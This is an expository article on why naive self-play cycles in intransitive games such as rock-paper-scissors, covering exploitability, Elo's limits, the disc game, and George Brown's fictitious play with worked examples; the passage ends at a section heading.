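# Why naive self-play cycles in intransitive games, and how fictitious play was proposed to fix it

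## Games without a best strategy, and how to measure weakness in them

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1949, is a method for learning a game against an opponent who is also learning. Each player repeatedly picks the best reply to the average of everything the other has done so far. Decades later, the method became important to researchers who train game-playing programs, because many such programs learn by playing against themselves. In some games, the strategies beat each other in a loop, and a program that only learns to beat its own latest version can go round that loop without becoming any harder to beat. Rock-paper-scissors is enough to illustrate the game theory behind both this problem and fictitious play.

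### Payoffs, strategies and equilibrium

In rock-paper-scissors, two players each choose an action at the same time. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a 3×3 table called the payoff matrix describes the whole game. Each row is an action of one player (the row player), each column is an action of the other, and each entry is what the row player earns.

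| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

This game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A single matrix $A$ is therefore enough to give both players' payoffs, as Shah points out in lecture slides for a University of Toronto course. The row player tries to make the payoff large, and the column player tries to make it small. Chess and Go are also zero-sum.

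A pure strategy is a single choice, such as always playing rock. In chess, it is a complete plan with a move for every position that could arise, so the matrix is enormous, but the same theory applies. A player using a mixed strategy picks among pure strategies at random. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined a mixed strategy as a collection of non-negative numbers, one for each pure strategy, that add up to 1 and give the probability of each choice. If $p$ holds the row player's probabilities and $q$ the column player's, the row player's average payoff is $pAq$, the sum of the matrix's entries, each weighted by the probability of landing on it.

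Suppose the column player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Rock then earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 on average, paper earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and scissors earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. These three averages make up the vector $Aq$. Paper is the best response, meaning the strategy that earns the most against this opponent. A mixture earns a weighted average of the three numbers, which cannot exceed the largest of them, so there is always a pure best response. If several actions tie for the highest average, each is a best response, and so is any mixture of them.

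A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each of which is a best response to the other. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one if players may mix. *The Minimax Theorem* (Daskalakis, 2017) recounts that John von Neumann had proved this for two-player zero-sum games in 1928. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players choose each action a third of the time. The rules treat the two players alike, so neither can average more than 0 in equilibrium, and the column player's mixture must therefore leave every row earning 0 or less. For the rock row, this means scissors is no more likely than paper. Similarly, the paper row requires that rock is no more likely than scissors, and the scissors row requires that paper is no more likely than rock. All three conditions hold only if the probabilities are equal.

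In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees that no opponent can push its average payoff below a fixed amount called the value of the game, which is 0 here. But the equal mixture also averages only 0 against a player who always picks rock, when paper would win every round. *StratFormer* (2026), a system for modelling opponents in poker-like games, starts from this trade-off. An equilibrium strategy wins less than it could against a weak player, while a best response wins more but may itself be easy to beat if the guess about the opponent is wrong.

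### Ladders and loops

In a different game, each player names a whole number from 1 to 10, and whoever names the lower number pays the difference. Ten is the best choice against every opponent, nine is the next best, and so on. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game like this transitive, meaning that some rating $f$ exists such that strategy $v$ earns exactly $f(v) - f(w)$ against strategy $w$. In the number game, the rating is the number itself. Transitive games are easy to learn, at least in principle, because the opponent's rating only subtracts a constant from the learner's payoff. The learner therefore arrives at the same best strategy whichever opponent it practises against.

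No rating of this kind can exist for rock-paper-scissors. It would need $f(\text{paper}) - f(\text{rock}) = 1$, $f(\text{scissors}) - f(\text{paper}) = 1$ and $f(\text{rock}) - f(\text{scissors}) = 1$. The left sides of these equations add up to 0, but the right sides add up to 3. A game is intransitive when its strategies beat each other in a loop like this, so nobody can rank them from worst to best.

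Most games people play have both transitive and cyclic elements. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that a very broad class of symmetric zero-sum games splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which a strategy's wins against some opponents exactly offset its losses to others. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues hypothesized that loops are most common among middling strategies and become rarer towards the strongest play, which gives the spinning-top shape of the title. They also proved that Go contains a loop of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Hardly any human would play the strategies in that loop, so it doesn't conflict with a club player's sense that players can be ranked by skill. But a program that starts from random moves may have to get past the middling strategies, where loops are thought to be most common.

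### Exploitability

Where no strategy is best, a more useful question is how much a well-prepared opponent could take from a given strategy. The standard measure is exploitability. For a pair of strategies $(p, q)$ it is

$$E(p,q) = \max_i (Aq)_i - \min_j (pA)_j .$$

The first term is the most the row player could earn against $q$ by switching to a best response. The second is what the row player would be left with if the column player switched to a best response against $p$. Their difference is the total that the two players could gain by switching, because the row player's possible gain is $\max_i (Aq)_i - pAq$, the column player's is $pAq - \min_j (pA)_j$, and the current payoff $pAq$ cancels when the two are added. Neither gain can be negative, so exploitability is never below zero, and it equals zero only when neither player can gain by switching, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

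If both players always choose rock, $Aq$ is the first column of the matrix, (0, 1, −1). Its largest entry is 1, because the row player could switch to paper and win every round. $pA$ is the first row, (0, −1, 1), and its smallest entry is −1, because the column player could do the same. Exploitability is therefore 1 − (−1) = 2, the highest this game allows. If both players use the equal mixture, every entry of both vectors is 0, so exploitability is 0. If both play the 50/30/20 mixture from earlier, exploitability is 0.3 − (−0.3) = 0.6. In all three cases the players break even against each other, so their scores alone would not distinguish the cases.

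This quantity has several names. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) calls it the duality gap. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) call the total NashConv and use exploitability for the total divided by the number of players. On that scale, two players who always choose rock score 1 instead of 2. Published figures for two-player games can therefore differ by a factor of two solely because they use different definitions.

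### Better results, same weakness

A learner can improve its record and become easier to beat in the same step. For example, suppose a learner in the row seat starts with the equal mixture against the earlier column player with the 50/30/20 mixture. It wins a third of its rounds and loses a third. Training against this one opponent teaches it to play paper every time. It then wins 50% of rounds and loses only 20%, because the opponent doesn't play scissors often enough to punish the change. But the equal mixture guaranteed an average of 0 against anyone, while constant paper loses every round to scissors, so the exploitability of the pair rises from 0.3 to 1.3.

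*Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the same result on a larger scale. One agent practised only against a fixed baseline program and beat it by an average score of 14.5 to 0.1 over 20 matches. A second agent, which had also practised against itself, beat the baseline by a smaller margin. When the two agents played each other, the first lost by an average of 0.7 to 14.3.

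Even a result against a very good opponent can mislead. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on Leduc poker, a miniature poker game. The agent lost by 0.72 per game to a strategy from CFR+, an algorithm designed to approach equilibrium. Its exploitability, measured as the undivided total, was 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player who picks actions at random. The loss to CFR+ greatly understated this weakness because an equilibrium strategy plays safely and isn't designed to exploit an opponent's worst mistakes.

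Ratings help by pooling results from many opponents, but they also depend on which opponents are chosen. Elo, the best-known system, gives each player a number $r$. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) gives Elo's predicted probability that player 1 beats player 2 as $1/(1+e^{-(r_1 - r_2)})$. With one number per player, Elo can only rank players from weakest to strongest, so it cannot represent a cycle. If three players always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively, Elo assigns them equal ratings and predicts an even contest in every pairing, although the same player wins each pairing every time.

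Ratings are even more misleading when the players are not evenly spread across strategies. Suppose eight rock players, one paper player and one scissors player all play each other once, and a draw counts as half a win. The ratings that best fit the results put paper at the top and scissors at the bottom, and they give paper a 98% chance of beating scissors, even though paper always loses that match. Adding more rock players would raise paper's rating further without changing its play or its weakness. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out more generally that near-copies of an agent can distort Elo ratings and quickly increase their prediction error.

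Researchers report exploitability instead in small games, but they can't compute it in large ones because the calculation needs an exact best response. Timbers and colleagues put heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em at around $10^{160}$ decision points and Go at about $10^{170}$. Researchers can still train an opponent specifically to attack one fixed agent. The amount this opponent wins is a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is.

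In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to attack KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attackers used less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo and won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. One still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet the attackers play Go badly. This makes the results a real example of intransitivity, since the attackers beat KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and human amateurs beat the attackers. KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor and become far stronger than the best humans, but it still had this weakness.

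Match results can still be informative. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) compared several learning algorithms by exploitability and by head-to-head play, and the two rankings largely agreed. Timbers and colleagues also describe a limitation of exploitability. Because it measures only the worst case, it can fail to distinguish strong players from weak ones in games where all losses count the same. In chess, a strong program with one fatal line of play is maximally exploitable, and so is a program that resigns on move one, though the first is clearly the better player.

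### Self-play

In self-play, a program learns by trial and error while playing against itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the technique by an agent's interactions with copies or past versions of itself.

One attraction of self-play is that it needs no human games. DeepMind's AlphaZero (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*) was given only the rules and started from random moves. After four hours of training it had overtaken Stockfish, a champion chess program that relied on hand-tuned human knowledge, and the finished version lost none of their 100 match games. Researchers have since applied self-play to language models. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes systems in which a "Challenger" sets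 problems and a "Solver" learns by answering them, with little or no human-written training data.

The other attraction of self-play is that a copy of the learner is always an even match, however good the learner gets. Players learn little from opponents who are much stronger or much weaker than they are. Under Elo's formula, if a player currently wins with probability $P$, a small improvement in skill changes the win rate in proportion to $P(1-P)$. This is 0.25 at even strength and about 0.01 for a player who already wins 99% of games, so the same improvement changes the second player's win rate by roughly a twenty-fifth as much. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies to wrestle and to take penalty kicks, and they call this kind of matching a natural curriculum.

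Self-play can prepare an agent for a particular opponent better than training against that opponent does. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, agents that trained against their own current version did better than agents that trained only against a fixed scripted player named Smart, even in matches against Smart. Training was short, however, and the specialists might have caught up given enough time, as the air hockey specialist did against its baseline.

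Self-play assumes, as Balduzzi and colleagues spell out, that a version able to beat the one before it can also beat all the earlier ones. This is true in a transitive game but can fail in an intransitive one, where the learner may keep beating its latest version while cycling through the same strategies.

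## Why replying to the latest opponent goes round in circles

Suppose each new version of a program learning rock-paper-scissors is an exact best response to the version before it. Game theorists call this idealised form of naive self-play iterated best response. If version 1 always plays rock, then version 2 always plays paper, version 3 always plays scissors, and version 4 always plays rock, just like version 1. Later versions repeat the same three choices in the same order, however long training continues.

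Exploitability stays at 2, the highest value this game allows, because every version uses a single action that some other action always beats. The training record still looks like steady improvement, because every version beats its predecessor in every round.

### Why the sequence must repeat

The same thing happens in any game with a finite number $n$ of strategies. With a fixed rule for breaking ties between best responses, each strategy has exactly one reply. Among the first $n+1$ versions, at least two must use the same strategy. Each version depends only on the one before it, so whatever followed the first of these two must also follow the second, and the sequence keeps repeating in a loop.

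If the loop has length one, the strategy is a best response to itself, and two copies of it form a Nash equilibrium. In a symmetric zero-sum game, where both players have the same options and payoffs, a strategy earns 0 against its own copy, so a best response to it earns at least 0. If the best response earns exactly 0, the current strategy is already a best response to itself, and a learner that changes only when it can gain will stop there. If it earns more, it beats the current strategy. A loop of two would therefore require A to beat B and B to beat A, which is impossible, so every loop that isn't an equilibrium has at least three strategies.

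If a game is not symmetric, replies can cycle even when each player has only two actions. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. When the players take turns replying, the first matches the second's coin, the second switches, and this repeats forever.

Such loops are common in large competitive games. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, generated payoffs at random and let two players take turns replying to each other's last move. With ten strategies per player and a correlation of −0.7 between their payoffs (−1 would make one player's gain the other's loss), only 2.7% of games had no loop. Alternating best responses can stop only at an equilibrium in pure strategies. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response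 dynamics in random bimatrix games*, give a formula for the chance that a random zero-sum game has one, which is 30% with three strategies per player and about 1 in 9,000 with ten. They also proved that the longest loop typically grows in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies.

Replies cannot loop when both players receive the same payoff. Each reply raises the shared payoff until neither player can raise it further, so play never returns to an earlier pair of strategies. In a zero-sum game, one player's reply undoes the other's gain, so play can cycle.

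Pangallo and colleagues studied games with randomly drawn payoffs, and they leave open whether games designed by people have fewer loops. More sophisticated learners also failed to settle more often in games with more loops. In simulations with 20 moves per player, the share of loops in a game's best-reply structure accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in how often each of six learning algorithms, including fictitious play, failed to settle. Fictitious play settled more often than the loops alone predicted because, unlike alternating best responses, it can reach mixed equilibria.

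A learner can get stuck in a loop even when the game has a best strategy. For example, rock-paper-scissors could have a fourth action that beats each of the other three but earns only 0.1. Nothing beats this action, so two players who use it are in equilibrium. But a learner that starts with rock never tries it, because paper earns 1 against rock, scissors 1 against paper, and rock 1 against scissors. In an example from Pangallo and colleagues, each player has four moves, and from one starting position the players enter a loop if one of them moves first but reach an equilibrium if the other does.

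### Averaging the loop

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, averaging over the loop works. The learner spends a third of its time on each action, and the equal mixture is the equilibrium, so a player who picked one of the saved versions at random each round would be impossible to exploit.

But this is luck, and a small change to the payoffs removes it. Suppose rock now wins 2 from scissors, while the other two wins are still worth 1.

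| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −2 | 1 | 0 |

Paper is still the best response to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors, so the loop is unchanged and each move is still played one third of the time on average. Against that average, rock earns $(0 - 1 + 2)/3 = 1/3$, paper earns 0 and scissors earns −1/3. Either player could gain 1/3 by switching to rock, so exploitability is 2/3. It returns to exactly 2/3 after every complete loop, however long training continues.

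To find the equilibrium, let $r$, $p$ and $s$ be the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. All three actions must earn 0 against this mixture, which requires $2s = p$, $r = s$ and $p = 2r$. The solution is (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The larger prize for rock makes paper more common, because paper stops an opponent from choosing rock all the time.

Iterated best response cannot find these proportions because a best response depends only on which action earns the most, and the larger prize never changes that here. If rock won 10 from scissors, the learner would repeat the same loop, but the equilibrium would put 10/12 on paper, and the average of the actions in the loop would have an exploitability of 6. Fictitious play also keeps an average, but it chooses each reply against that average, so the size of the prizes can affect how long it stays with each action.

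Averaging has another weakness in the game with the fourth action. The loop never reaches the equilibrium action, so no weighting of the versions in the loop includes it.

### Small steps

So far, the learner has jumped from one pure strategy to another. Neural networks usually learn in small steps, so a learner might instead shift slightly towards paper, then slightly towards scissors. The disc game, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, is a simple setting for checking whether such a learner settles somewhere in the middle.

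An agent in the disc game is a point $v = (v_1, v_2)$ inside a circle, which here has radius 1. Against an agent $w$, it earns

$$\phi(v,w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1 .$$

This equals the product of the two agents' distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from $v$ to $w$, measured anticlockwise. An agent therefore beats any opponent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to any opponent less than half a turn clockwise. Three agents spaced evenly around a ring beat each other in a cycle, as rock, paper and scissors do. An agent at the centre draws with everyone, so the centre is the equilibrium. An agent at distance $r$ from the centre loses by at most $r$, against an opponent on the rim a quarter turn clockwise. Two copies of it therefore have an exploitability of $2r$.

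The agent now improves against a copy of itself by following the gradient, the direction in which a small move raises its payoff fastest. With the opponent held at $w$, the gradient with respect to $v$ is $(w_2, -w_1)$. The opponent is a copy, so $w = v$ and the gradient is $(v_2, -v_1)$. Its dot product with the agent's position is $v_1 v_2 - v_2 v_1 = 0$, so the gradient is at right angles to the line from the centre to the agent and has no component towards the equilibrium. With infinitely small steps, the agent circles at a constant distance from the centre, and its exploitability stays the same.

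Steps of any finite size make the result worse, because the agent spirals outward. A step of size $\eta$ along the gradient takes the agent to $v + \eta(v_2, -v_1)$. By Pythagoras's theorem, this multiplies its squared distance from the centre by $1 + \eta^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$, a lap takes about 63 steps and leaves the agent 37% further out. With $\eta = 0.01$, a lap takes about 628 steps and adds 3%. Smaller steps slow the spiral but cannot reverse it. Yet each new version beats the previous one by $\eta r^2$. At $\eta = 0.1$, the agent also beats every version from the last 31 steps, but it loses to the version from 40 steps ago, which is more than half a lap behind.

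Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) show in *Disc Game Dynamics* that essentially any symmetric zero-sum game can be written, exactly or to any desired accuracy, as a weighted sum of disc games in suitable coordinates. They also discuss the replicator dynamic, a standard model of evolution in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. In a zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses every strategy, this process stays at a constant distance from the equilibrium, measured by KL divergence, when time is continuous and moves away from it when time advances in steps.

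In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (2004), Cartlidge and Bullock saw similar cycling in a simulation that evolved two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players against each other for 256 generations. Each player's genes gave its probabilities for the three actions, so a nearly perfect player, with genes of 33, 33 and 34, was always possible. The populations still cycled, about once every 40 generations. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) reports that naive self-play also quickly cycled through rock, paper and scissors policies in reinforcement learning experiments on a version of rock-paper-scissors.

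Playing the latest version against its opponent's ancestors should reveal a loop, as the 40-step example suggests. If the loop is regular, a chart of these results shows diagonal bands of wins and losses. But Cartlidge and Bullock found no regular bands in 22 such charts from published work. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten were an irregular patchwork. In their own simulations, both irregular cycling and random drift produced patchworks, so a patchwork alone is weak evidence of a loop.

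### The ladder and the loop in one game

Balduzzi and colleagues split a game into its transitive and cyclic parts as follows. Let $f(v)$ be the average payoff of strategy $v$ against all opponents. The transitive part of the game is $f(v) - f(w)$, which treats this average as a rating. The cyclic part is whatever remains:

$$\psi(v,w) = \phi(v,w) - \big(f(v) - f(w)\big).$$

Every strategy averages 0 in the cyclic part. The ratings average 0 because one strategy's win is another's loss, so averaging $\psi(v,w)$ over all opponents $w$ gives $f(v) - f(v) + 0 = 0$.

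In the weighted game above, the ratings are 1/3 for rock, 0 for paper and −1/3 for scissors. Subtracting the difference in ratings from each payoff leaves the cyclic part of the match. Rock loses 1 to paper despite a rating 1/3 higher, so the cyclic part is −4/3. Rock wins 2 from scissors with a rating 2/3 higher, which leaves 4/3. Paper loses 1 to scissors despite a rating 1/3 higher, which gives −4/3 again. The weighted game is a ladder with rock at the top, plus ordinary rock-paper-scissors at stakes of 4/3. Averaging the loop failed because the equal mixture cancels the cyclic part but not the ladder, so rock still earns 1/3 against it.

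The split depends on how much each opponent counts towards the average. If paper counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, as in the equilibrium, all three ratings are 0 and the same game is entirely cyclic. Rock therefore ranks first because the opponents were weighted equally, and its rank does not make it a good action to choose.

The split also explains why beating the last version in a purely transitive game means beating all the earlier ones, since each win requires a higher rating. If the game has a cyclic part, a version can beat its predecessor without a higher rating, as every version in the disc game does.

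Self-play can work well for a long time in a game that combines skill with cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a cigar-shaped game in which an agent has a skill level between −100 and 100 and a position in a ball of radius 1 where the payoffs are cyclic. The cyclic part adds at most 1 to the payoff, so a skill lead of more than 1 decides any match. An agent trained by self-play follows a corkscrew, gaining skill while it circles. On the way up, it beats all its earlier versions, the recent ones because they are less skilled and less than half a turn behind it, and the older ones because they trail by more than 1 in skill. Once it reaches the maximum skill, it keeps circling without improving.

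### Forgetting is a different problem

A network can also start losing to earlier versions of itself because it has forgotten how to beat them. Ficici and Pollack's *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution* describes forgetting as the loss of acquired traits that a player later needs. A neural network stores all its skills in the same weights, so training on one task can overwrite what it learned on another.

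Successive rounds of training can interfere with each other even without a loop of strategies. In *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (2017), researchers trained networks on Attacker-Defender games, first with a small value of a parameter $K$ and then with a larger one. The early training helped at lower difficulty settings, but at higher ones the two rounds of learning interfered badly with each other. The change between rounds was in the task, so a cycle of counter-strategies could not have been the cause.

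A learner with a perfect memory can still cycle. A rock-paper-scissors program could store every past opponent and the right reply to each. But if its goal is to beat the latest opponent, it will still switch from paper to scissors when that opponent plays paper. It then no longer beats rock, and memory can't prevent this because no single action beats both rock and paper.

Researchers often describe forgetting and cycling as one problem. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, names forgetting as the most salient drawback of self-play and illustrates it with the loop from rock to paper to scissors, though that loop can occur without forgetting. The developers' research paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, does attribute cycles to the game itself, which it describes as having a vast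 space of non-transitive strategies. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still combines the two ideas, describing cyclic behaviour in which agents may forget how to play well against their earlier versions.

A table of results between saved versions is not enough to distinguish forgetting from a loop in the game itself. Three saved versions of a forgetful network can also beat each other in a loop, because a player with a missing skill is still a strategy in the game. A more informative test would be to train the latest network against both its predecessor and the older version that beats it. If it learns to beat both, the earlier loss was probably due to forgetting. If every gain against one brings a similar loss against the other, the structure of the game is the more likely cause, although a network too small to hold both skills could fail in the same way. Watson and Pollack (2001),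 in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, found that evolving populations could also oscillate because strategies had several dimensions, or because a player's results against current opponents differed from an outside measure of its quality.

People still confuse forgetting with cycling partly because one remedy can treat both. *BRExIt* (2022) trained agents to play Connect 4 against opponents drawn at random from all past versions, and credits this method with preventing both problems. Playing old opponents gives a network practice at old skills and also changes what counts as a good reply. Other remedies, such as distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's choices, address only forgetting. DeepMind used distillation to help AlphaStar retain its skills. In rock-paper-scissors, it could preserve a network's ability to play rock, but paper would still be the best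 response to a rock player.

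## 1949 to 1951: Brown's procedure and Robinson's proof

Iterated best response fails in the weighted game because each reply is based only on the opponent's last action, so Brown's procedure uses all the opponent's past actions instead. Brown was a statistician at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and he wanted a way to compute solutions of zero-sum games.

Von Neumann's 1928 theorem shows that these games have solutions but doesn't give an easy way to find them. The algebra that solved the weighted game works only if one knows which actions the equilibrium uses. In *Notes on the Solution of Linear Systems Involving Inequalities*, Brown (1949) explains that solving a game generally comes down to knowing which part of the payoff matrix to invert. A game with 40 actions per player has about $10^{23}$ square submatrices, too many to try. Von Neumann, George Dantzig and others had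 proposed step-by-step methods, but the number of steps appeared to grow faster than the number of rows and columns in the matrix.

Each step of Brown's procedure adds one row and one column of the matrix to running totals. For a 40×40 game this takes 80 additions, plus a search for the largest of 40 numbers and the smallest of another 40. Brown estimated, from talks with staff at the Harvard Computation Laboratory, that its Mark III computer could do 1,000 such steps in comfortably under an hour. Washburn (2001), in *A New Kind of Fictitious Play*, notes that choosing the actions needs only comparison and addition, and very little memory beyond the matrix. A person can also do the steps by hand, and Brown attached a worksheet with 25 steps of a 4×3 game.

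A fast method for solving games would also have been useful outside game theory. Linear programming is the problem of minimizing a linear function, such as a cost, subject to linear constraints. Brown points out that any such problem can become part of a game whose solution also solves the original problem, if that problem has a solution. Brown's procedure was published in 1951 as a three-page chapter in a book of economics papers. A 1952 review of the book, *Activity analysis of production and allocation*, traces the book's 25 papers to a RAND-supported conference on mathematics in economics, held in Chicago in June 1949.

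### Two statisticians

Brown introduces the method by imagining a statistician who has never heard of game theory and has to play the same game many times. In each round, the statistician might reasonably choose the action that would do best against the mixture of actions the opponent has used so far. The procedure simulates two such statisticians playing each other.

The name comes from the title of the 1951 chapter, *Iterative Solution of Games by Fictitious Play*. The play is fictitious because no match takes place. One person or machine works out both sides' moves to find the averages. According to the encyclopedia entry *Fictitious play*, von Neumann and Morgenstern had already used "fictitious player" in a different sense, for an extra player with only one strategy who is added to a game to make it zero-sum.

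Economists later took Brown's two statisticians more literally. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) studied models similar to fictitious play to ask how real players might come to hold correct beliefs about each other. Brown was interested in computation, for which it doesn't matter whether anyone would really play this way.

### The update

Each player keeps a running score for every action. The row player's score $R_n(i)$ is the total that action $i$ would have earned against everything the column player did in the first $n$ rounds. The column player's score $C_n(j)$ is the total that the row player's past actions would have earned against action $j$, so the column player wants it to be low. All scores start at zero. In each round, the players choose

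$$i_{n+1} = \arg\max_i R_n(i), \qquad j_{n+1} = \arg\min_j C_n(j),$$

and then add the matching column and row of the payoff matrix to the scores:

$$R_{n+1}(i) = R_n(i) + A_{i\,j_{n+1}}, \qquad C_{n+1}(j) = C_n(j) + A_{i_{n+1}\,j}.$$

They also count how often they have used each action. Dividing the counts by $n$ gives the average strategies, $\bar p_n$ for the row player and $\bar q_n$ for the column player. Dividing the row player's scores by $n$ gives $A\bar q_n$, the payoff of each action against the column player's average strategy, so the action with the highest score is a best response to that average. The players can skip the division when choosing, because it doesn't change which score is highest.

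The same update in terms of averages is

$$\bar p_{n+1} = \bar p_n + \frac{1}{n+1}\,(b_{n+1} - \bar p_n),$$

where $b_{n+1}$ puts all its probability on the newest action. The fraction in front is the step size. The tenth action moves the average a tenth of the way towards itself, and the thousandth moves it a thousandth of the way. Early mistakes therefore never leave the record, and Washburn remarks that later good choices can only swamp them.

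When several actions tie for the best score, Brown allowed any convenient tie-breaking rule. His worksheet uses the lowest-numbered action.

The scores also bound the value of the game, which lies between $\min_j C_n(j)/n$, the amount the row player's average strategy guarantees, and $\max_i R_n(i)/n$, the most the column player's average strategy can lose. The difference between these bounds is the exploitability of the two averages. A chapter of UCLA lecture notes, *Approximating the Solution*, works through a 3×3 game whose value is 0.5. After 13 rounds, the best bounds so far are 0.385 and 0.5, and by round 91 the lower bound is 0.4835. Anyone running the calculation can stop when the bounds are close enough, whereas the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programming, gives no answer until it has finished. The notes recommend fictitious play for matrices of about 50×50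 and larger, though in 2001 Washburn still called simplex the method of choice for most games.

Brown could not prove that the bounds always meet. He knew that if the averages converge, they converge to an equilibrium, because once they are close to their limits, the players use only actions that are best responses to those limits, so the limits put weight only on best responses. From his trials and related differential equations, he conjectured that the gap between the bounds shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ whatever the size of the matrix. Even at that speed, each extra decimal place takes ten times as many rounds. Brown called this painful and suggested using another method for the final step if high accuracy mattered.

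### Taking turns or moving together

The players choose simultaneously in the update above, but they take turns in Brown's version. The row player moves first in each round, and the column player replies to an average that already includes this move. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, traces how the alternating version dropped out of the literature. Textbooks of the 1950s still described it, but in 1964 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley chose simultaneous moves for simplicity. A 1983 textbook by Szép and Forgó described the alternating version in detail before switching to the simultaneous one, and Berger knew of no later work that mentions alternation.

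Whether players move simultaneously or take turns can change the outcome. Suppose two players each earn a point whenever they choose the same one of two actions. If they start on different actions and move simultaneously, both switch in the next round and fail to match again. If they take turns, the second player matches the first immediately. Berger uses this difference to prove that the alternating version reaches an equilibrium in a wide class of games without exact payoff ties, where a single quantity rises whenever one player makes an improving switch. At the time, nobody had proved the same for simultaneous moves. The RAND mathematician Julia Robinson proved that both versions converge in zero-sum games, and she noticed that the alternating one seemed faster in numerical examples.

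### Rock-paper-scissors again

Suppose two players use the simultaneous version in ordinary rock-paper-scissors and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. The game is symmetric, so they always choose the same action, every round is a draw, and both players have the same scores. All scores start at zero, so they begin with rock.

| Round | Action | Rock's score | Paper's score | Scissors' score | Exploitability of the averages |
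|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | Paper | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Paper | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Paper | −3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Scissors | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | Scissors | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 7 | Scissors | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 8 | Scissors | 1 | −3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 9 | Scissors | 2 | −4 | 2 | 0.44 |

Play still cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, but a player now stays with an action until another does better against the opponent's whole record of play. According to Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, the runs last 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 rounds and so on, so after $9k^2$ rounds, for any whole number $k$, each player has used rock $3k^2 - 2k$ times, paper $3k^2$ times and scissors $3k^2 + 2k$ times.

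The surplus of scissors over rock, $4k$, grows much more slowly than the total, so all three shares approach one third. At these moments the highest score is $2k$. Each player could therefore gain $2k/9k^2$ per round by switching to a best response, and the exploitability of the averages is

$$\frac{2 \times 2k}{9k^2} = \frac{4}{9k}.$$

This is 4/9 at round 9 and about 0.044 at round 900. It doesn't fall steadily; in round 4 it rises from 0.67 to 1.

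The players don't have to start on the same action. In *Fictitious Play* (2025), a set of course notes with code, one player starts with rock and the other with scissors, and after 1,000 rounds every share is within 0.03 of one third. Brown's alternating version does better at first. When it starts from rock with the same tie-breaking rule, its exploitability after nine rounds is 1/9, a quarter of the figure in the table.

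### The average settles, but play does not

Under fictitious play, the simultaneous players never stop cycling, but each cycle takes longer than the last. By round 900, they have gone through 30 runs of a single repeated move, and they have just played scissors 59 times in a row. By round 90,000, the latest run is 599 rounds long.

The current strategy is still a single action, so its exploitability stays at 2, as under naive self-play. If training stopped at round 900, a player using the latest strategy would play only scissors and lose every round to an opponent who plays rock. The safe strategy is the average, which picks each action independently at random, with probabilities of 280/900 for rock, 300/900 for paper and 320/900 for scissors.

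Using the procedure against a real opponent is risky for the same reason. *Approximating the Solution* gives an example in which the row player earns $\sqrt 2$ if both players choose their first action, 1 if both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. An equilibrium strategy guarantees the row player about 0.59 per round. But if the row player uses fictitious play, a column player who knows this can predict each move and choose the other action. The row player then earns 0 in every round after the first, even though both players' action frequencies still converge to the equilibrium.

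### The games that defeated naive self-play

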